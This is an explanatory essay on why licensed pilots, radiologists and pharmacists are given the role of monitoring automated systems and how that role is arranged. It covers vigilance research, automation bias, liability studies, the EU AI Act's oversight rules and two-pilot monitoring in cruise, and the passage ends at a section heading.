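# Pilots, radiologists and pharmacists as monitors of automated systems: why they are given the role and how it is arranged

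## What a monitoring role is and why people find it hard

In a monitoring role, a machine does the routine work and a person must notice its errors and correct or stop them. Airline pilots, radiologists and pharmacists do this for part of their working day, and in each profession law and practice reserve the role for someone with a licence.

Pilots, radiologists and pharmacists may all have to monitor machines that are nearly always right. On an ocean crossing, an autopilot holds the aircraft's height, speed and course. At each waypoint, one of the two pilots compares position and fuel with the flight plan and usually finds that they agree. A radiologist reads a screening mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts of a woman who has no symptoms. Software has already scored the images as low risk, but the radiologist must decide whether to call her back for more tests. In a pharmacy, a robot counts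 tablets into a vial and labels it, and the pharmacist is responsible for what is inside.

The pilot supervises a continuous process. A fault can start at any moment, and the aircraft keeps flying while the crew works out what has happened. The radiologist reviews each case. The image stays on the screen until the radiologist has finished, and every case ends in a decision. A pharmacist can review each vial in the same way or, where the rules allow, open a sample of vials and infer from them whether the robot is working properly. Sampling suits faults that repeat. If a robot is putting the wrong tablet in one vial in ten, a random sample of 30 vials will include at least one bad one about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). If only one vial in a thousand is wrong, a sample of the same size will include a bad one about 3% of the time.

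*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight of AI systems, similarly distinguishes real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs before they do harm, from systemic oversight, which looks at results over days or weeks and leads to the system being redesigned or retrained.

In any form of the role, a monitor must look at the right thing, notice that something is off, judge what it means, and act while action still helps. Someone who manages each of these four steps nine times in ten completes all four only about two times in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). A pilot who sees the speed falling and understands why, but reacts too late, is no better off than one who never looked. For the last two steps, Gaube and colleagues say the monitor needs enough understanding to recognise that action is due and enough control to carry it out. Without that control,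 the monitor is responsible for preventing harm but has no means of doing so.

### The arithmetic of rare faults

Suppose 10,000 items go past a checker and 10 of them are faulty. The base rate, the share of items that are faulty, is 0.1%. The checker catches 80% of the faulty items, which is the check's sensitivity. It passes 98% of the good items, which is the check's specificity, and wrongly stops the other 2%.

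| | Faulty items | Good items |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 8 | about 200 |
| Passed | 2 | about 9,790 |

When one item in 1,000 is faulty, only about one in 26 of the items the checker stops has a real fault. If half of 10,000 items were faulty, the same checker, with the same eye and judgement, would be right about 4,000 of the 4,100 items stopped. Overall accuracy doesn't help in judging the checker either. This checker is right 98% of the time when faults are rare, but someone who passed every item would be right 99.9% of the time.

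The problems monitors look for are usually rare. In North America, screening finds about three or four cancers in every 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. Monitors learn from experience that a suspicion usually comes to nothing, which affects how readily they call a stop the next time they suspect something.

### Watching for something that seldom happens

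Systematic research on how well people keep watch began during the Second World War. British airborne radar observers on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay missed more and more of the blips that marked German submarines as a watch wore on, despite good training and strong motivation. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a National Academies book, recounts that the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In his Clock Test, a pointer moved round a dial in regular steps, and the subject had to report the occasional double step. Accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then declined gradually over the rest of a two-hour session. In later experiments with other tasks, the fall was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15.

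The vigilance decrement is the fall in a person's detection of rare events as a watch goes on. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, whereas urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, according to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research. In a 1958 experiment that the review describes, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline.

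What exactly declines is still in dispute. A tired observer might become worse at telling a signal from a non-signal, might start to demand more evidence before reporting one, or might simply stop attending for stretches. Signal detection theory separates the first two possibilities. It takes the hit rate (the sensitivity of the check) and the false-alarm rate (one minus its specificity), converts each to a z-score, a position on the bell curve in standard deviations, and computes two numbers:

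d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The measure d′ shows how well the observer tells signals from non-signals, while the criterion, c, is higher when the observer is more reluctant to say "yes". Reviews in the 1970s attributed most of the vigilance decrement to a stricter criterion. A 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies found a real loss of discrimination across many kinds of task. Critics replied in 2016 that this loss could be an artefact, because false alarms that are already close to zero have little room to fall, and growing reluctance then looks like poorer discrimination. More recent work adds evidence for lapses of attention. *The vigilance decrement* concludes that no single explanation will cover all the cases, which seems right given how much the tasks differ.

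The review also cautions that laboratory results may not apply to real workplaces. The best-known laboratory curves come from tasks with about 30 signals an hour, while a pilot on a long crossing may see none. Radiology differs even more from these tasks, because a mammogram stays in view and the reader can look at it for as long as necessary.

But people also miss rare things in still images. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues first tested this by changing only how often a target appeared. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of displays with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

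For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, to the normal workflow of a hospital screening service. They spread the cases over nine months so that cancers stayed at about 1% of what the 14 radiologists saw. Six of the same radiologists later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers. The group missed 30% of the 50 cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six laboratory readers. The false alarm rate was lower in the clinic, at 20% against 27% in the laboratory, though that difference could be chance.

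The two formulas convert these rates to a criterion of about 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory, so the readers were more reluctant to call a case abnormal when cancer was rare. They also give a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, which would mean somewhat poorer discrimination in the clinic. The difference in d′ may not be reliable, because the readers were doing real work in the clinic and taking part in an experiment in the laboratory. Evans and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and point out that no clinic could run at 50% cancers without its staff noticing.

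Across the wider literature, studies consistently find that people become more reluctant to report a target when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion shifted by 1.8 standard deviations towards "absent", but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. Professional searchers did not differ reliably from novices. The shift in real workplaces may be smaller, because the less precise studies reported larger effects, a common sign of selective publication. The shift was also bigger in experiments that told people after every trial whether they had been right, which few workplaces do. But it could be larger in cancer screening, because the effect grew as targets became rarer and most of the experiments had targets in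 2 to 5% of trials, well above the screening rate.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, instead attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. They asked 60 people to search for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of displays and tracked how often their minds drifted. Both accounts could be true, but they suggest different remedies. Changing the consequences of a miss might help a reluctant observer, while someone whose mind is wandering needs a break.

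Neither kind of remedy has been easy to find. Wolfe's group tried seven changes to the task, including forcing people to respond more slowly. The only one that raised detection was short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback. It also raised false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

### Leaning on the machine

The radar observers and the mammogram readers had to find the target themselves, but in a modern monitoring role the machine usually gives an answer first. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the lack of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on hiring software, gives the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, who distinguish two resulting errors. These are omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because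 the machine did not flag it, and commission errors, in which a person follows a machine's instruction or alert that is wrong.

Omission errors are the more troublesome of the two for someone whose job is to catch what the machine misses, because nothing on the screen prompts a second look. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that automation bias is strongest when a machine advises a clinician that a case is normal. It also describes complacency, a related problem that is worst when the system has generally been reliable, the person has several tasks at once and the shift is nearly over. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, also links complacency to manual tasks that draw the operator's attention away from the automated one.

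It can seem reasonable to a monitor to check less. Checking takes effort, the machine has been right the last thousand times, and other work is waiting. But a monitor would also see a long run of correct outputs in the hours before a failure.

### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why the difficulty comes with the design of the job in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial process control. She described how designers who regard human operators as unreliable automate whatever they can. This leaves operators with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. The two most important are watching for failures and taking over when one occurs.

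She relied on Mackworth when she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when little is happening. The measured decline is serious but less severe than that. In three well-known laboratory curves, detection falls by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points over a watch of 80 minutes or more, and people still catch at least half the signals. Her practical conclusion holds up better. She concluded that rare abnormalities need an automatic alarm, and that somebody then has to notice when the alarm has stopped working.

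Judging the computer's decisions is no easier, and Bainbridge called it "an impossible task". If engineers installed the computer because it can weigh more factors than a person, and faster, a person cannot check its decisions as they happen. The monitor can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, and may have no sound basis for that judgment.

Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without use. A practised operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, but someone who has only watched for months may overshoot, correct and overshoot again. Monitors also have to take over when the process is already going wrong and controlling it requires more skill than usual. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A monitor responding to an alarm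 has to take over without that preparation.

This matters more when no one can stop the process. She recommended automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap, and gave an aircraft in flight as an example of a process that someone must stabilise instead. A radiologist can ask for another image and a pharmacist can set a doubtful vial aside, so their work depends mainly on noticing and judging, and much less on manual speed.

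Her remedies were a period of hands-on control in each shift or, failing that, regular simulator practice. She observed that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on training. According to lecture slides that NASA hosts, a higher degree of automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails.

*Ironies of Automation* argues its case with few measurements of its own, and not everyone accepts the picture of people that later researchers built on it. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) objects that the field treats variation in human performance as a liability to remove or control, even though few of its own solutions would work without people who adapt. The objection is fair, because a pilot who overlooks a slow drift may also improvise when no procedure fits, and removing all discretion from the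 role would remove the improvisation along with the lapses.

### When a second check helps

An obvious response to a weak check is to add another. Suppose two checkers each catch 80% of faults. If their misses are independent, meaning that a miss by the first makes a miss by the second no more likely, both will miss only 4% of faults (0.2 × 0.2). On average, fewer than one of the 10 faulty items in the earlier example would get through, instead of two. But if either checker can stop an item, the number of good items stopped by mistake roughly doubles, from 200 to nearly 400.

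The chance that both checkers miss a fault is the first checker's miss rate multiplied by the second's miss rate on the faults the first missed. If the first checker misses 20% of faults and the second misses half of those, 10% of all faults get through. If the second misses all of them, the extra check adds work without catching any more faults.

Two checkers can miss the same thing for several reasons. A faint tumour is faint for every reader. Two people who work from the same wrong record will both find that everything agrees with it. A second checker who already knows the first answer may rely on it instead of looking afresh, which is automation bias when the first checker is a machine. One of the seven changes that Wolfe's group tried without success was having two people search the same display together. Hiding the first answer until the second is recorded stops the second checker from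 relying on it, but a faint tumour is still hard for both to see, so the true figure for two such checkers will usually be above 4%.

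## Why a licensed professional is given the role

Airlines, hospitals and pharmacies have five reasons for putting a licensed person in charge of a machine that does most of the work. Machines fail in situations their designers did not foresee, and someone must be able to finish the job. The law makes a particular person responsible. Regulators approve the machine assuming that a person will use it in a stated way. Courts and insurers need someone to hold to account. Finally, the professions defend their work.

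Only two of the reasons for giving a licensed professional the role can be purely about catching and correcting errors. These are unforeseen failures and, if someone has checked that a person can do what the approval assumes, the terms of approval. The other three reasons, which are legal responsibility, the needs of courts and the interests of a profession, mostly determine who answers for an error, even one that nobody could have caught. A hospital could satisfy all three with a radiologist who signs every report and never corrects the software.

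### When the machine cannot go on

Designers cannot plan for every combination of events. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, a study of how people assign blame after accidents with automated systems, Elish (2019) points out that this is as true of current machine learning as of autopilots, and that most accidents come from combinations nobody anticipated.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris in 2009. Ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot cannot work without an airspeed reading, so it disconnected, and the crew had to fly by hand. The flight computers also dropped their usual protection against a stall, in which the wings meet the air too steeply to hold the aircraft up. One pilot raised the nose and the aircraft stalled. It hit the Atlantic a little over four minutes after the tubes froze, killing all 228 people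 on board.

Someone had to take over that aircraft, but having a crew aboard did not save it. Elish notes that two of the three pilots had flown most of their hours in Airbuses, where crews spend more time monitoring than controlling. She thinks regulators and manufacturers contradict themselves by treating automation as safer than the crew until something goes wrong, and then expecting the crew to be safer.

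In radiology, the software's weaknesses are better known. According to *Radiologist burnout*, an article on how AI affects the profession, current software performs poorly on low-quality images, unusual patterns and rare lesions. A radiologist can read these images without the software. This takes longer, and the radiologist has seldom seen rare lesions either, but there is time to ask a colleague.

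The argument for a licensed monitor is weakest for a robot that fills vials. Designers can list most of its faults in advance, such as a container loaded with the wrong drug, and any careful person can count tablets by hand when it breaks down. The robot cannot detect a prescription that was already wrong when it arrived, such as a dose far too high for the patient. Catching that error takes a pharmacist's knowledge, but it has little to do with monitoring the robot.

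In all three jobs, handling unforeseen failures takes skill, and a licence is only a rough guide to skill. It shows that the holder passed the required examinations, and a regulator can revoke it, but it doesn't measure how often the holder notices a rare fault. Airline pilots come closest to being measured in this way, because they practise failures in a simulator at regular intervals.

### The person the law makes responsible

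Under the US federal rule 14 CFR 91.3, the pilot in command is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to" the operation of the aircraft. Elish reports that courts have consistently relied on that authority to decide who is liable, even though software now controls the aircraft for most of a flight. Along with this responsibility, 91.3 gives the pilot in command the power to depart from other flight rules as far as an emergency requires. A separate rule for airlines, 14 CFR 121.544, assigns the task of monitoring to whichever pilot is at the controls but not flying, while the pilot in command remains responsible for the flight as a whole.

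Pharmacies divide responsibility in a similar way. US state rules make a pharmacist-in-charge responsible for how the pharmacy and its machines run, while the pharmacist who does the final check is responsible for the individual prescription. The pharmacist-in-charge can prevent errors by choosing good procedures, but may not be there to catch the error when a robot fills a vial wrongly.

In radiology, the physician who signs the report is responsible for its contents, whatever the software marked. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a 2025 review, confirms that traditional legal doctrine puts liability on clinicians, but adds that opaque software complicates this. If nobody can reconstruct why a program missed a tumour, it is hard to decide whether the physician relied on it carelessly or the developer tested it badly.

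### What the approval takes for granted

Elish explains that the approval of an autopilot depends on the pilot. The autopilot counts as working correctly as long as the pilot gets a specified amount of time to take control when something fails. If the pilot has that time and still loses control, the autopilot has met its standard, and only the pilot can have failed. She objects that regulators certify the autopilot as a piece of software, although the software and the pilot together keep the aircraft safe.

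Her evidence for this is US guidance on small aeroplanes, which did not govern the A330. The rules for airliners have also moved towards her position. Since 2013, long after the A330 entered service, 14 CFR 25.1302 has required manufacturers to design cockpit equipment so that trained crews can safely do the tasks that go with it.

Regulators also approve medical software for a stated use. If software is approved to assist a physician who reads the images, the approval does not cover letting it read them alone. State rules can similarly allow a pharmacy robot only if a pharmacist checks its output or tests the robot.

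An approval of this kind makes the person part of the safety case, but it doesn't establish that the person can do what the safety case requires. A standard may assume, for example, that a pilot will understand a failure within three seconds when the pilot actually needs ten.

### How mock jurors judge a missed finding

Courts cannot question or punish a machine, so Elish accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable. But the way jurors assign blame also affects how a monitor will want to behave.

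Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment that Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. More than 1,300 people acted as mock jurors in a hypothetical malpractice case against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. They saw the radiologist as more culpable when AI had correctly found it. Bernstein said that missing something the AI had found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI. Penn State, whose researchers worked on the study, also reports that jurors were less likely to find the radiologist liable when the AI had reached the same interpretation, and that telling jurors how often the AI was wrong reduced the blame.

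The effect of error rates makes sense, because most flags are false alarms when problems are rare. A radiologist may dismiss flags all day and nearly always be right, but the jury sees only the one dismissed flag that was correct.

In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the same group then tested whether a different routine would help. The 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed on a CT scan, which left the patient with irreversible brain damage. Nearly 75% found a failure in the duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it twice, although the mistake and the injury were the same. Brian Sheppard, a law professor and co-author, told Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* that such results help hospitals decide whether to buy an AI product, what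 workflow to require and when to settle a case. They may well, but a hospital that adopts a second reading on this evidence is doing so for legal protection, because the experiment could not show that a second reading finds more bleeds.

Experiments on treatment decisions support the same conclusion. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave each of 2,000 US adults one of four versions of a case in which a physician accepts or rejects an AI's advice and the patient is harmed. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the study and extended it to Germany, where judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. They analysed answers from 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians.

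The case concerned a woman with ovarian cancer. The AI recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a non-standard one, and the physician followed the advice or gave the other dose. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision. The average ratings from the US adults, arranged by the dose that the patient received, were:

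| Dose given | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

For either dose, the physician was rated about 0.4 points lower for going against the AI. The German physicians were more lenient overall, but they too rated a colleague who rejected standard advice (5.31) below one who accepted it (6.03). Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that physicians have a strong incentive to follow an AI that recommends standard care.

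These differences are modest and come from one invented case, and every average was on the favourable side of the scale. A real trial would also have lawyers and expert witnesses. Still, their direction is awkward for a monitoring role, which exists so that someone will disagree with the machine when it is wrong. If disagreeing with the software adds to the legal risk, a cautious radiologist will recall more of the women it flags, including many who are healthy. If a miss looks more forgivable when the software missed it too, the radiologist has less reason to look hard at the images it has passed.

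The threat of blame is unlikely to improve attention much, because urging Mackworth's observers to concentrate had no effect. Liability may do more good when it falls on an employer, who can change staffing, breaks and training.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish, an anthropologist, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a complex system fails, despite having had only limited control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

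She argues that this happened to the pilots of Flight 447. French investigators identified several causes, including the frozen tubes, the feedback from the aircraft's systems, and the crew's training and responses. American news reports concentrated on the pilots. CNN's story mentioned only in its second half that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the tubes, though not yet on this aircraft. The stall warning had also misled the crew. At extreme angles, the computer treated its readings as invalid and the warning stopped. When a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid and the warning came back.

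The best reply to Elish is what later happened in her own case. On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of corporate manslaughter and called them "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash, according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026). It fined each company the maximum of €225,000. Both had consistently blamed pilot error, and a lower court had acquitted them in 2023. AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) quotes the presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, as saying that the lower court had overlooked "the causal chain within which the pilots' actions occurred".

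So a court can shift blame from the pilots to the companies that built the aircraft and trained its crew. The verdict took 17 years and may not stand, because the companies said they would appeal. It also doesn't refute Elish, who was writing about how the public, mainly in America, sees blame and left legal liability aside.

Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a computerised radiotherapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The blame went to the manufacturer. The technician had no way to see the malfunction, and investigators had traced it to the software by the time the public heard of it. This suggests that monitors are most exposed to blame when a fault was visible, at least in hindsight. Radiologists who work with AI are in that position. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions keep the software's findings permanently on the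 stored images, where a lawyer can later point to a finding the radiologist dismissed. Pharmacists are just as exposed, since anyone can open the vial and compare the tablets with the label.

Personal responsibility can also protect the monitor. A captain who answers for the flight can refuse to take off, and a pharmacist who answers for a prescription can refuse to release it, even if a manager objects. This protection is of little use to someone who has 200 vials to check in an hour. Elish's criticism applies fully where an employer assigns the responsibility without the time or means to act on it.

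### What the professions want

Professional bodies have an interest in keeping their members in the role, but they also know a lot about how the work goes wrong. Pilots' unions oppose proposals to leave one pilot alone at the controls during cruise. Pharmacists disagree about how much of the final check a technician or a machine should be allowed to do. A position that protects jobs may still be correct, but the profession's interest in it is a reason to ask for evidence beyond the profession's own claims.

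Members of these professions often want to keep the work and share the blame. AP's *Brazilian Grieving Father Still Seeks Justice After Airbus, Air France Guilty Verdict* reports that the French National Union of Airline Pilots was satisfied with the Paris verdict and said responsibility should not fall on the pilots alone when so much else had failed. Radiologists are divided on who should be responsible. In a survey by the European Society of Radiology, 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility when an AI system caused harm, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. In another survey, over 52% of the Society of Breast Imaging members who responded named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress.

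### Whether an oversight rule can make things worse

Green (2022) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that a law requiring human oversight can do harm if the oversight doesn't work. Green examined 41 laws, proposals and official documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made entirely by machines, 14 stress the discretion of the human decision-maker, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green found little evidence that people can do what any of these policies require. People judge the quality of an algorithm's output poorly, and they are typically wrong when they override it.

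Green also concludes from this that people will accept a flawed system if they believe in the human check on it, even when that check is weak. The Wisconsin Supreme Court acknowledged that COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, is imperfect, but allowed judges to consider its scores in sentencing as long as they used their discretion. If judges cannot tell a good score from a bad one, their discretion corrects nothing, even though it was the court's condition for allowing the scores. When harm follows, the vendor and the agency can blame the official who made the final decision. Green notes that much of his analysis also applies outside government. A hospital makes the same mistake if it buys mediocre software because a radiologist will always make the final decision.

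Pilots, radiologists and pharmacists have an advantage over Green's judges because they can check a system's output against other evidence. A radiologist has the image, a pharmacist has the tablets, and a pilot has other instruments. They can still overlook this evidence, as the missed mammograms showed. A judge has nothing to check a prediction of future arrest against, and learns much later, if ever, whether it came true. Green also cites a more encouraging result from a child-welfare office in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of a screening program's errors.

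His plan would still put checks on the machine. An agency would first have to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and could start only after public review and approval. Airlines and hospitals are well placed to supply such evidence, because they can test a monitor in a simulator or a clinical trial before relying on one. His argument can be read more as a demand to measure what licensed monitors catch than as an objection to using them.

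### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, meaning those that could seriously affect health, safety or fundamental rights. Gaube and colleagues describe its purpose as reducing the risks that remain after technical safeguards are in place.

The provider, the company that develops the system, has most of the duties. It must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves abnormally and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, decide not to use the system, and stop it. They should remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people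 with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Neither article requires the overseer to hold a licence. Any requirement that a radiologist sign the report comes from national rules on medical practice. Article 14 goes further than many of the policies Green criticised, because it covers the overseer's means of disagreeing with the system as well as the right to do so. But it doesn't specify how many errors an overseer should catch, and an overseer who understands automation bias can still accept a wrong result.

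These duties do not apply yet because an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation. The law firm Taylor Wessing confirms that medical devices belong to the product group, so the duties will apply to high-risk radiology software from 2 August 2028. The original date for such products was 2 August 2027, according to DQS's *The "Stop-the-Clock" Mechanism Takes Shape*.

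The duties may also be lighter for medical devices than Article 14 suggests. The amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* allows limits on several requirements, including human oversight, where product legislation already protects people at least as well. The European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to adopt the detailed rules.

Article 14 will matter much less to pilots and pharmacists. Aircraft systems come under EU aviation law, which must take the Act's requirements into account but does not apply them directly. Mondaq reports that machinery has received a similar exemption, and a robot that counts tablets by fixed rules may not be an AI system.

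## How two pilots share the monitoring in cruise

Cruise is the long, mostly level part of a flight between the climb and the descent, when three automated systems do most of the flying. The autopilot moves the control surfaces to hold the aircraft's height and direction. The autothrottle adjusts the engines to hold its speed. The flight management system, a computer that stores the route, calculates the aircraft's position and gives the autopilot a path to follow. It may also manage thrust and keep track of fuel.

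None of these systems can detect whether the crew entered the right route. If a pilot types a waypoint one degree too far north, the aircraft will fly there accurately, and its displays will show it on course. The crew therefore have to check what they enter. They also agree changes of route and height with air traffic controllers, monitor the weather and fuel, keep a diversion airport in mind, and take over when a system fails.

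Two advisory circulars from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), recommend how two pilots should divide the monitoring. They are *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (AC 120-71B, 2017) and *Flightpath Management* (AC 120-123, 2022). Federal rules require airline pilots to monitor, but the circulars are advice, and each airline writes its own procedures.

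### Pilot flying and pilot monitoring

At any moment, one pilot is the pilot flying and the other is the pilot monitoring. The captain and the first officer can each take either role. The pilot flying controls the flightpath (the aircraft's trajectory, speed and height), even when the autopilot is on. The FAA advises pilots to stay involved by "mentally flying the aircraft", which means working out what it should do next and checking that it does.

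The pilot monitoring watches the flightpath and the aircraft's systems, calls out deviations and intervenes if necessary. They also do most of the work unrelated to the flightpath, such as sending messages to the airline. If the pilot flying has to do something distracting, they should hand over control first and become the pilot monitoring.

This arrangement keeps one pilot's mind on flying the aircraft, but it gives the interruptions to the pilot who is supposed to catch mistakes. A change in the FAA's list of duties helps a little. In 2017 the list made the pilot flying responsible for managing the flightpath and the pilot monitoring responsible for watching it. The 2022 list makes both pilots responsible for watching it. If the pilot monitoring is busy with a weather report, the pilot flying can still catch a mistake, as long as neither assumes that the other is looking.

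Pilots change roles aloud so that both know who is flying. In the exchange the FAA recommends, the pilot giving up control says, "You have the flight controls." The other answers, "I have the flight controls." The first pilot then repeats, "You have the flight controls," and looks to confirm that the other has taken over. The handover should also include a summary of what the aircraft is doing.

A pilot who comes back from a break needs a briefing from the pilot flying. It should cover the state of the aircraft and its systems, the latest instructions from controllers, which automatic modes are active, and where the aircraft is going next. The pilot flying might say that the aircraft is level at 37,000 feet and following the stored route, that fuel is 300 kilograms below plan, and that a controller has promised a higher level in 20 minutes. A returning pilot who hadn't been told about the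 climb could mistake it for a fault.

The pilot monitoring used to be called the "pilot not flying". According to a 2016 recommendation by ACT ARC, a committee that advises the FAA on airline training, the FAA began to emphasise the new term in 2003 because "it makes better sense to characterize pilots by what they are doing". The old term described only what the pilot was not doing, and accidents in which poor monitoring played a large part were still happening.

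Pilots cannot tell from a new name what to look at. Fourteen years later, the FAA reported that airlines' manuals still did not always define the two roles clearly. ACT ARC also repeated an industry warning that telling pilots to pay more attention will not work, and it wanted airlines to train them in specific skills, such as recognising when a colleague has fixated on one task and stopped communicating.

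### Confirming what the autopilot is doing

An autopilot has many modes. In one, the aircraft follows the stored route, and in another it holds a heading that the pilot has chosen. On many aircraft, a pilot can turn the heading knob and see the new number appear, but the aircraft keeps following the stored route because nobody has engaged the heading mode.

The flight mode annunciator prevents this kind of confusion if someone reads it. It is a strip of short labels, usually at the top of each pilot's main flight display, that shows which modes are controlling the thrust, direction and height, whereas a knob shows what a pilot has asked for. The annunciator can also show armed modes, which will take over when a certain condition is met.

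The usual routine is to read each change aloud from the annunciator, so that the other pilot can check it. Some airlines teach a sequence called "Confirm, Activate, Monitor, Intervene". Suppose a controller lets the aircraft skip two waypoints and fly straight to a third:

1. One pilot enters the shortcut in the flight management system, and the other confirms that it is the right waypoint before anything happens.
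2. The first pilot activates the change.
3. Both pilots check the annunciator and watch the aircraft turn the way they expected.
4. If it does something else, the pilot flying corrects it, by choosing another mode or by flying manually.

Confirming an entry before activating it is especially useful because some mistakes take a long time to show. A wrong height limit at a waypoint 500 miles ahead has no effect until the aircraft approaches it, and by then the crew may have forgotten the entry. The FAA cites an airline industry guide to data entry that mentions a sample of reports in which pilots missed 44% of the errors.

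The FAA found that calling out every mode change works well until the crew get busy, when the callouts are sometimes the first thing they drop. Some airlines therefore require a callout only when a change is unexpected or comes at a critical point in the flight. This seems sensible for a busy descent. In cruise, however, modes may not change for an hour, so calling out every change takes almost no effort, and hearing a callout also regains the attention of a pilot whose mind has wandered.

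### An hour in cruise

Airlines set their own timings and checklists, but the work of an ordinary hour follows the waypoints.

Shortly before a waypoint, one pilot checks that the course and distance of the next leg in the flight management system match the printed or electronic flight plan. As the aircraft passes the waypoint, both pilots can see whether it turns onto the new course, and the pilot monitoring records the time and fuel.

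In the fuel check, the crew compare the fuel remaining with the plan, then check that the fuel remaining and the fuel used add up to the fuel at departure. Suppose an aircraft left with 60.0 tonnes and should have 42.0 tonnes left at this waypoint, but the gauges show 41.2. Separate meters measure how much fuel has flowed to the engines. If they show 18.8 tonnes used, the total is 60.0, and the engines have burned more than planned, perhaps because of a headwind. If they show only 18.0 tonnes used, the total is 0.8 tonnes short, and the crew must consider a leak or a faulty gauge.

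Both cases look the same to a pilot who only compares the gauges with the plan. The FAA tells pilots to remember that any display might be wrong and to look for other evidence. It also recommends "reasonableness checks", in which a pilot uses a rule of thumb to judge whether a computer's figure makes sense. For example, a pilot who knows that the aircraft burns about six tonnes an hour would question a forecast of ten tonnes for the next five hours, without repeating the computer's calculation.

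The crew also check the weather, looking for storms on the aircraft's radar and fetching new reports for the destination and for airports along the way. They should always know where they would go if an engine failed or a passenger fell seriously ill. The best choice changes as the aircraft moves, and an airport that was open at departure may since have closed or become fogbound. The crew work this out during quiet periods so that they don't have to do it in an emergency.

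The pilot monitoring normally handles the radio and reads back any new altitude the controller gives. The pilot flying listens and sets the altitude or checks the setting. Either pilot can catch a mistake if both heard the instruction, but this check is missing when one of them was talking to the airline or the cabin crew. The pilot who was listening should then tell the other what has changed.

Between these tasks, the crew check the systems pages, which show engine readings, fuel tanks, electrical power, hydraulics and cabin pressure. An alert will sound if a reading passes its limit, but a pilot can notice a reading that is changing while still normal, such as oil quantity that has dropped steadily since the last check. The pilots can notice such a change only if one of them remembers or wrote down the earlier value.

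### Extra checks over the ocean

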